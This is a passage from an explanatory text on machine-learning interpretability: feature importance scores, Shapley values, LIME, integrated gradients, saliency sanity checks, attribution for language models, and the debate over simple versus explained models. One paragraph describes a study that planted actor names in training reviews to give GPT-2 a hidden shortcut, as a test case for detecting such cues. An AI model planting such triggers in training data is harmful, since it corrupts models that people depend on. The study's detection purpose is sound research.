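| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 8 | 2 |

In the first model, shuffling replaces each value with an unrelated one. Both have a variance of 1, so their average squared difference is 1 + 1 = 2. In the second model, each copy has a weight of 0.5, so shuffling one copy gives an error of 0.5² × 2 = 0.5.

Retraining without one of two identical copies of a feature gives that copy a score of 0, because the new model can use the other. If a hidden copy may be inferred from the visible one, each copy has a Shapley score of 0.5. Whichever copy comes first lowers the error from 1 to 0 and the second adds nothing, and the score averages over both orders.

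These scores measure different things. The permutation scores correctly show which columns each model uses. The retraining score correctly shows that the analyst could stop collecting either copy, but not both, since retraining without both would raise the error from 0 to 1. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out that no single score can show a doctor, for example, both which biomarkers are related to a disease and whether a particular one is worth measuring when the others are available.

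Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive the two scores for any linear regression. With squared error, they are approximately:

$$\text{permutation} = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{var}(x_j), \qquad \text{retraining} = \beta_j^2\,\text{var}(x_j)\,(1 - R_j^2)$$

This R² is the same one used in the variance inflation factor, so the retraining score is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, divided by that factor. For the lender who recorded income twice, the two versions have a correlation of 0.98, and the one from the tax return has a weight of 0.76. Shuffling that column raises the squared error by 1.15, from 0.73 to 1.88, which is worse than the error of 1 from guessing the average for everyone. Deleting the column and retraining raises the error by only 0.02.

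### Impurity scores favour features with many values

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested the scores on features they knew to be useless in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 120 cases, each with a random yes/no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The random forests should have given all five the same importance, but the impurity scores strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

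A feature with more categories gives the algorithm more chances to find a split that looks good by luck. There is one way to divide two categories into two groups, but there are seven ways to divide four and 524,287 to divide 20. A lender that includes postcodes in its data should therefore expect them to get a high impurity score even if they are unrelated to default.

Strobl and her colleagues then made the two-category feature informative, with the outcome occurring in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. The impurity scores still failed to identify it, while permutation scores ranked it first in 93% of the datasets. But when they changed the rates to 45% and 55%, permutation scores ranked it first in only 19%, about the same as picking one of the five features at random. The useless features' permutation scores averaged about zero, but they varied most for features with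 many categories, so one of those features could easily come first in a single dataset.

Other methods can fix part of the problem. One forest chose features by a statistical test and trained each tree on a subsample drawn without repeats. It ranked the right feature first in 99% and 37% of the datasets. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a correction that removes the bias from impurity scores and adds almost no computing time.

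### Shuffling creates impossible cases

When two features are related, shuffling one produces combinations that don't occur in real data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Training did not constrain the model's predictions for pregnant men, so its errors on them may reveal little about how it makes predictions for real people.

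One simulation used ten features with known effects. The first five all had a coefficient of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks gave the correlated pair higher permutation importance scores than the other three, and often higher scores than a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear regression on the same data ranked the features correctly.

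To find out why, they trained forests on two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. In regions without data, the trees had to use averages of training cases from one end or the other of the observed range. The forest's predictions there varied with the second feature, even though it had no effect on the outcome. Shuffling tested the forest in exactly those regions.

Ewald and colleagues construct a more extreme case with two identical features that are unrelated to the outcome. A model that subtracts one from the other predicts zero for every real case, so neither feature affects those predictions. But shuffling either one stops them from cancelling, so each gets a permutation score of 2.

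In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues trained a linear regression with interaction terms on real data to predict house prices around Boston, in thousands of dollars. The share of land zoned for large plots had the highest permutation score, about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the score fell to 0.72.

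SHAP had the same problem, because it also combines values from different houses. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate, with other features cancelling it out. The calculation included imaginary houses with predicted prices as low as minus a million dollars. The scores of a random forest on the same data changed much less, presumably because a forest averages prices from its training data and so can't predict such low values.

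### What the conditional scores cost

The usual remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. In another version, the analyst predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. In the lender example, each applicant's shuffled tax-return income would stay close to the income on their form.

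This requires training an extra model for every feature, although shuffling was attractive partly because it avoided training more models. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that these models can be simple, so training them usually takes less computation than retraining the main model. But the scores depend on how good the extra models are. When Borgonovo and colleagues used a different technique, called knockoffs, to restrict the shuffling of the zoning feature, the feature's score was 54 instead of 0.72.

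Conditional scores measure only the information that a feature doesn't share with the others, so a low score doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Two identical features both get a score of zero. In the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 lowers each one's true conditional score from 0.167 to 0.033, although both coefficients are still 1.

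### How stable are the rankings?

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested whether models trained on different samples of the same data rank the features in the same order. They used 13 classification datasets and 13 datasets with numerical outcomes. For linear models, including ridge and lasso regression, they ranked features by coefficient size. For single trees, random forests and boosted trees (sequences of trees that correct each other's errors), they used impurity scores. They also applied permutation and Shapley scores to several models, and for neural networks they added up attributions of individual outputs.

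They repeated the training 100 times, each time on a random 70% of the cases, and compared the ten highest-ranked features with a measure called average overlap:

$$\text{AO} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

$A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features in two rankings. The measure is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if their top tens share no features. It gives the most weight to the first few places.

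Rankings were often unstable, even for simple models. Ridge logistic regression had an overlap of 0.81 on tumour gene activity data, but only 0.22 on a DNA dataset. On the DNA dataset, permutation scores for a random forest had an overlap above 0.9, while every other method, including single trees, was below 0.3. Across all the datasets, random forests gave the most stable rankings, whether scored by impurity or by permutation. Linear models and trees were usually more stable than neural networks, and Shapley scores were among the least stable.

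Different methods also ranked features differently when trained on the same cases. In classification, every pair of models gave the same prediction for at least 70% of the test cases on average, but most pairs of rankings had an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3. Rankings from single trees, random forests and boosted trees had an overlap of about 0.4. Ridge logistic regression and a linear support vector machine are both weighted sums. They agreed on 91.7% of predictions, but their rankings had an overlap of 0.34, so someone reading their largest coefficients would get different explanations for nearly the same predictions.

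Gan and colleagues conclude that rankings are notably less stable than predictions. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because two models that guess at random between two equally common outcomes would agree half the time. The overlap between rankings also depends on the number of features. On a wine dataset with 13 features, most methods had an overlap of about 0.9, but two random rankings of 13 features would average 0.42. With thousands of genes, random rankings would have almost no overlap, and many genes probably carry nearly the same information, so a model may predict almost as well with a different top ten.

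They also found that accuracy was a poor guide to stability. When they compared methods within each dataset, accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two of the 13 classification datasets and two of the 13 others. When they compared datasets for each method, they found no significant relationship. Each comparison had so few points that it could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and many of the trends were positive. Still, an analyst can't assume a ranking is stable just because the model is accurate.

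A stable ranking can still be wrong. An impurity score that always puts postcodes first is stable, even if postcodes don't belong there. Gan and colleagues treat stability as necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

Averaging across many models can reduce the instability. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend averaging the models' predictions and then scoring the combined model, instead of scoring each model and averaging the scores. Averaging scores removes some random variation, but each score still reflects the faults of its own model. Averaging predictions gives a more accurate model to score, so the estimated importance is usually closer to the true one. This is more useful to a researcher studying a disease than to a lender checking the one model it uses.

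### Shapley scores and causes

A feature can have a positive Shapley score even if the best model doesn't need it. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), three features form a chain in which each equals the previous one plus noise, and the outcome equals the third feature plus noise. A model needs only the third feature. But averaging each feature's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them gives Shapley scores of 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, because the first feature contributes when it is added before both of the others, and the second contributes whenever it is added before the third.

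Martin and Haufe criticize Shapley scores on causal grounds. The scores they study compare the best possible predictions with and without each feature, and Martin and Haufe show that the signs of these scores can be just as misleading as those of coefficients. In their breakfast example, carbohydrate gets a negative Shapley score for diabetes, just as it got a negative coefficient.

In a second simulation, a model predicted diabetes from body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. Patients with a high BMI had diabetes more often, but a high BMI got a negative Shapley score. The score is a weighted average of four comparisons. BMI alone and BMI among patients who match on both blood measurements each get a weight of one third. BMI among patients with the same glucose and BMI among patients with the same average blood sugar each get one sixth. A high BMI itself raises glucose,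 so if two patients have the same high glucose, diabetes is less likely to be the cause in the heavier one. The score was negative because the negative comparisons outweighed the positive one, which was BMI alone.

The proposed alternative, cc-Shapley, measures what a feature would indicate if someone had set the other features to particular values rather than observed them. Setting a patient's glucose from outside would break its link with both BMI and diabetes, so the misleading comparison disappears. BMI then gets a positive score and breakfast gets zero. On real measurements of proteins in cells, switching to cc-Shapley turned one protein's mixed or negative score into a slightly positive one, closer to that protein's relationship with the target when considered alone.

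To compute these scores, the analyst needs to know which features cause which, and generally can't learn this from the same data. The scores also describe the disease better than they describe a model. An accurate model lowers its estimate when a patient has eaten a large breakfast, so a score of zero for breakfast would mislead a doctor checking that model.

### Finding a feature that leaks the answer

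Importance scores are most useful when one of them is suspiciously high. Suppose the lender whose records include calls from debt collectors trains a random forest on them. The forest misclassifies only 3% of held-out borrowers, because their records also include calls made after the default. Shuffling the call column raises the error to 19%, while shuffling any other column raises it by less than one percentage point. This gives an analyst good reason to ask when the calls took place. After removing the column and retraining, the lender finds that the forest's real error is 17%.

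The numbers are invented, but Molnar and colleagues list debugging among the main uses of such methods. The score helped the analyst choose which of perhaps two hundred columns to investigate first. It couldn't show that the calls came too late, so the analyst had to find out how the lender kept its records.

The same check can miss a leak that is spread over several columns. The records might contain ten near-copies of the leaked information, such as calls, letters and collection fees, which the model averages. In the earlier example with a variance of 1, each of ten exact copies would have a permutation score of 0.02, and removing any one copy and retraining would give a score of zero. Shuffling all ten together, so that each borrower gets another borrower's full set, would give 2. Hooker and Mentch recommend testing related features jointly for this reason. A high score is a reason to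 investigate a feature, but a feature with a low score may still contain leaked information.

### Different models with the same scores

Suppose two unrelated features each take the value −1 or +1 with equal probability. Three models compute their sum, their difference and their product, and each predicts its own outcome perfectly:

| First feature | Second feature | Sum | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
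| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

In all three models (the sum, the difference and the product of two features), both features have a permutation score of 2. But increasing the second feature raises the sum and lowers the difference, and its effect on the product depends on the first feature. Someone who knew only the scores couldn't tell which model they had or predict its output for a single case. The scores are a useful check because they can show that a model relies on something it shouldn't, but they don't describe how the model uses its features.

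Adding a plus or minus sign to each score wouldn't solve this. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) proves that a feature can have the highest SHAP score in a model but no overall direction, for example when both very low and very high values raise the prediction. Analysts often add a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one feature changes. The plot would reveal such a curve, but it uses impossible combinations of values when features are related, and its averages can hide interactions. For the product model, each feature's plot is a flat line at zero, although the two features together determine every prediction.

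## What does it show to attribute a neural network's output to its inputs?

Input attribution divides one output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photo or the words of a letter. Importance scores describe a whole dataset, so they can't show a rejected applicant which facts counted in their own case. For a logistic regression, multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value for that input gives an attribution on the log-odds scale. A neural network has no such coefficients, and researchers have proposed many attribution methods that give different answers.

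### Gradients, occlusion and LIME

The gradient measures how steeply the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes it as the natural counterpart of a coefficient. One backward pass through the network gives this slope for every pixel. But like the slope of a logistic regression's predicted probability, it differs from case to case and can be close to zero when the model is confident.

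Occlusion hides part of the input, for example by covering a patch of a photo with grey, and measures the change in the output. It can miss cues that duplicate each other. If a network rejects anyone with a missed payment or a low income, and an applicant has both, hiding either one alone doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides many parts at once in random combinations. For a photo, the program divides the image into patches, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs each copy through the network. It then fits a linear model to the results:

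$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here f(z) is the network's output for copy z, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The program keeps only a few patches, and their coefficients w are the explanation. Someone who uses LIME to understand a neural network is therefore reading a small linear model.

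Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Removing words one at a time worked much less well on the trees, where changing a single word often doesn't affect the prediction.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, add up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The baseline stands for the absence of information, such as an entirely black image. The attribution to input i is:

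$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The slope at an input can miss that input's effect on the output. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which wrongly suggests that x had no effect on the output. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients use the average slope between x = 0 and x = 2. The function's slope is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

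The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness, but there are several ways to divide that total. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values, which average over the orders of adding the inputs, assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

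### Linear models and the choice of baseline

In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients reduce to the coefficient times the distance from the baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The table applies this to the log-odds of the applicant with two missed payments, 60% of the limit used and an income of 40 thousand. One baseline sets every feature to zero. The other is a typical borrower with one missed payment, 30% used and an income of 50 thousand.

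| | Coefficient | Compared with zero | Compared with a typical borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.7 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Limit used | 0.02 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Income | −0.06 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Total | | +0.2 | +1.9 |

Income lowers the risk in one column and raises it in the other. Both results are correct, because an income of 40 thousand is more than nothing and less than 50 thousand. A rejected applicant probably wants the second comparison, but the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

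The method also has the same problems as reading coefficients. In the credit-card model, having many cards instead of few gets an attribution of −0.81, although borrowers with many cards defaulted more often. For the lender who recorded income twice, the attribution to each copy can change sign from one sample to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If two equally good models rely on the two incomes in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the incomes tied.

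### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known success of attribution, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used Google's existing Inception neural network to turn each photo into a list of numbers, then trained a logistic regression on those numbers to tell wolves from huskies. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The logistic regression's coefficients wouldn't have revealed the role of snow, because they applied to numbers with no obvious meaning.

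The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

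No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The students also never judged a good classifier, and explanations might have made them distrust that one too.

Another of the experiments partly answers this second objection. Participants chose between two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The first had 94% accuracy on held-out posts but only 57% on web pages about the same subjects. It relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. The second, trained on posts with many such words removed, had 89% accuracy on held-out posts and 69% on the web pages. Participants who saw explanations of a few posts were good at picking the second classifier, even though the first had higher accuracy on held-out posts.

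*LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined the husky photo and found that LIME's result depends on the colour used to cover the hidden patches. Covering snow with its own average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change. *LIMEtree* therefore questions whether the snow was important. However, it appears to have used a general image classifier, which recognised breeds such as chihuahuas, instead of Ribeiro's wolf classifier, whose answers had followed the background in 60 other photos. The objection is a good reason to try several colours, but weak evidence that the wolf classifier ignored snow.

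### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Image attributions usually appear as heat maps, which can look convincing even when they don't depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if a map reflects what the trained network learned about birds, it should change as the weights are replaced.

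Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp outlines in a photo without using a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once. A heat map that displays only sizes doesn't show this change. The input can remain visible because the formula gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel equals the baseline, so the digit shows up in the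 map of any network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the integrated-gradients maps for those of a working network.

A method can pass the randomisation test without explaining the network. One that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. Whether a method fails depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025),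 and is most useful for ruling out a method on the images being studied.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Suppose a model has a single input, and its output is 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 2. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1. But the output could have risen steadily to 1, or climbed to 1.5 at x = 1 and then fallen steadily. Raising the input from 2 to 2.2 would take the first model's output to 1.1 and the second's to 0.9. Someone who knew only the attribution couldn't tell which model they had.

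Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this argument to models with many inputs. They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes within a small range around its present value. Their theorem needs three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model just adds up one curve per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
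- The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are, but linear models aren't.

Under these assumptions, any rule for drawing conclusions from the attribution satisfies:

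$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the user applies a rule to the attribution to detect whether the output is falling. The rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of reporting no fall when there is none. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

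The guarantee covers every possible model, including ones that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, such as credit applications. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

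The image results are less damaging than they sound, because the questions were about single pixels. Few people read a heat map one pixel at a time, and a method could get the question wrong for every pixel and still show that a classifier relies on the snow. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which give the right answer for a small enough change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running the model again. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect at least 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with how many features vary together, so a single feature needs only a handful.

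### Suppressors in neural networks

Attribution can also give a large share to a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the outcome but helps the model cancel noise. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

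The outcome is positive when the two signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The best model uses x₃ to remove the disturbance from x₁ and x₂, then multiplies the results to get (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Apart from a common factor, its gradients for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1, the gradients are −1, 2 and 3, so the largest belongs to x₃, which contains only the disturbance. LIME and a version of SHAP also attribute importance to x₃.

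The remedy, PatternLocal, is a local version of the conversion from filter to pattern. It takes the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around one case and measures how strongly each feature varies with that model's output among nearby training cases. In the example, it gives x₃ a score of zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images with shapes hidden in noise. It usually located the shapes better than other attribution methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate and neighbouring pixels had similar noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better. The edge detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. The researchers also tuned every method on images for which they knew the correct answers, which a hospital with real scans couldn't do. PatternLocal also needs enough similar training cases, and images that line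 up with one another.

They call the credit given to suppressors "false-positive", which is right if a doctor wants to know where the disease appears. But the model does use x₃, so changing it would change the output. An engineer checking the model needs to see this dependence, and PatternLocal would hide it.

### Attribution for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token using the prompt and everything it has written so far. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the model's own earlier words may therefore deserve much of the credit for its next word. The same attribution method gives a different result when the question is which part of the prompt led to the whole answer.

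To test an attribution method, researchers need cases where they know what the model relied on. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created such a case by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. They put one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only 72 of the 24,862 reviews contained a planted name, but accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points when they added the actor associated with the opposite sentiment to test reviews. Their own method, which traces the output back through the parts of the network that react to the names, detected the planted cue effectively. They also cite a 2022 study by Bastings and colleagues in which each attribution method's success varied with the type of planted cue and the method's settings.

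Grammar can also supply a known answer to check attributions against. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, had models choose between two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and measured how much of the attribution fell on the verb's subject. This test is weaker than planting a cue, because a model could pick the right form from some other word, and a correct attribution would then count as a mistake. They compared three methods that divide the output layer by layer, each of which had ranked first in an earlier evaluation against different methods. So the evidence doesn't show that any one method is best, and a method that finds a planted name may still miss another kind of cue.

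Most other comparisons delete the tokens with the highest attributions and measure how much the output changes. Deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model has seen, so the output may change partly because the text is unusual. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that several methods were competitive on Llama-3.1-8B when one passage contained the answer. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that a method needing one backward pass usually matched or beat integrated gradients with 20 steps, although integrated gradients did best for one model on a translation task.

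Attribution methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Plain gradients take one backward pass, while integrated gradients take between 20 and 300, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes gradient methods as computationally efficient, but warns that noise can build up in their scores as a language model generates text token by token. *TracLLM* (2025) searches long documents for the passages behind an answer by running the model on many altered versions of them, which takes hundreds of seconds per answer according to *AttnTrace* (2025).

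One way to save time is to use the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Averaging them is unreliable. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead used deletion experiments to learn how much each set of attention weights should count. Their method was about as accurate as running many deletions for every answer and took much less compute.

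### Using attribution as a check

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that detects pneumonia on X-rays, some of which have a label printed in one corner. Staff could check the network in three steps.

1. **State the expected cue.** Before seeing any maps, they write down where the evidence should be, here in the lungs, and what would count as a fault, such as the label. Otherwise they may accept whatever the map highlights, as one of Kaur's data scientists accepted the spike at age 38.
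2. **Compare with a randomised model.** They compute the maps again for a copy of the network with random weights, and compare the signed values as well as the pictures. If the two sets of maps are alike, they need another method.
3. **Intervene on the input.** They remove the label from X-rays that have it and add it to X-rays that don't, leaving the lungs unchanged. They try more than one way of filling the gap, because the filling can affect the output too.

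The third step provides the strongest evidence. When Eshuijs and colleagues replaced a random name with that of the actor from the negative reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83% to 64%. This shows the model used the name, regardless of what a map highlights. If changing the label has no effect, the staff should also change any other marks that could give the same information, since the network may use either. They can only test the cues they think of, so the map is still useful for suggesting where to look.

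## Is a simple model better understood than a complex model that has been checked?

After the three checks, the hospital's staff would know whether their network relies on the label in the corner of the X-ray, but not how it judges the lungs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read from the start, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

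### Rudin's case

Her first argument is that explanations of opaque models must be wrong in some cases. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so a useful explanation must differ from it in at least some cases.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that includes race could reproduce COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

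Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured how far explanations depart from a model whose workings they could read. They trained an additive model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, and used SHAP and LIME to rank its features. Even with 500 samples, SHAP reversed the model's own order for about 6% of feature pairs. LIME reversed about 19%, and its top ten features included only about six of the model's top ten. Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure importance slightly differently.

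Rudin's argument is strong against imitations of a whole model, but many checks don't imitate anything. If the hospital removes the label from an X-ray and the network's output changes, that result is exactly true of the network, though incomplete. Rudin criticizes incomplete explanations separately, using two heat maps of a dog photo, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same because they show which parts of the photo the network uses but not how it uses them.

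Rudin's second argument is that people wrongly assume they must give up accuracy to get a readable model. She thinks that on tables of meaningful features, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks and forests. As an alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, she offers three rules that a program called CORELS learned from Florida data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about complex models that a computer learned from data.

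Her better example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again improved the predictions far more. The most accurate final models were small and used meaningful features.

Rudin also has a theory of why accurate simple models should be common. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains at least one simple model. She also welcomes the instability of decision trees, since an expert can choose whichever of the equally good trees makes the most sense. This helps an expert who has to use the tree, but a tree chosen because it fits the expert's beliefs can't count as evidence for those beliefs.

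Her third argument is that people can correct a readable model and combine it with what they know. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

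### Lipton's answer

Lipton made the main counter-argument two years before Rudin's article. If a linear model needs heavily processed features to perform as well as a neural network, an analyst may have to choose between a linear model with inputs that are hard to interpret and a network with understandable inputs but calculations that are hard to follow.

Suppose a lender has each applicant's bank balance for every day of the past three years. A logistic regression on the raw balances would need about 1,100 coefficients, one per day, and could easily miss the people who run out of money shortly before each payday. A neural network might find that pattern by itself. The analyst could help the regression by adding a feature such as "months overdrawn in the week before payday", whose coefficient anyone can read. But if the analyst instead compressed the balances into fifty statistical summaries,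 some of them might predict well even though nobody could interpret them.

Lipton's objection therefore applies to some kinds of processing and not to others. Rudin regards building meaningful features as part of the job. The New York team still produced readable inputs from free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. Rudin's claim about accuracy also covers only data that has such features. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and sound.

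For images, she proposes redesigned networks. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A reader can see which two throats the network matched, but not why it scored them as similar, because the network learned its own measure of similarity.

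Lipton also warned against giving up predictive power just to win over people who distrust new methods. A hospital that insists on a readable model to gain its doctors' confidence may treat its patients worse. This risk grows with the amount of accuracy the hospital would lose.

### How much accuracy does a simple model lose?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on a 2022 health survey of 442,067 Americans. The table gives the AUC of four of them. TabICL is a pretrained tabular model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes the whole table of past cases along with the new cases, and predicts the outcomes of the new ones without further training.

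| Model | All 39 features | 37 features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Additive model | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

With 37 features, TabICL correctly ranked about 35 more pairs of people out of every 10,000 than logistic regression did, a difference of 0.0035. TabICL took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second. The study didn't include a single decision tree, so it supports the usual claim about simple models only for logistic regression.

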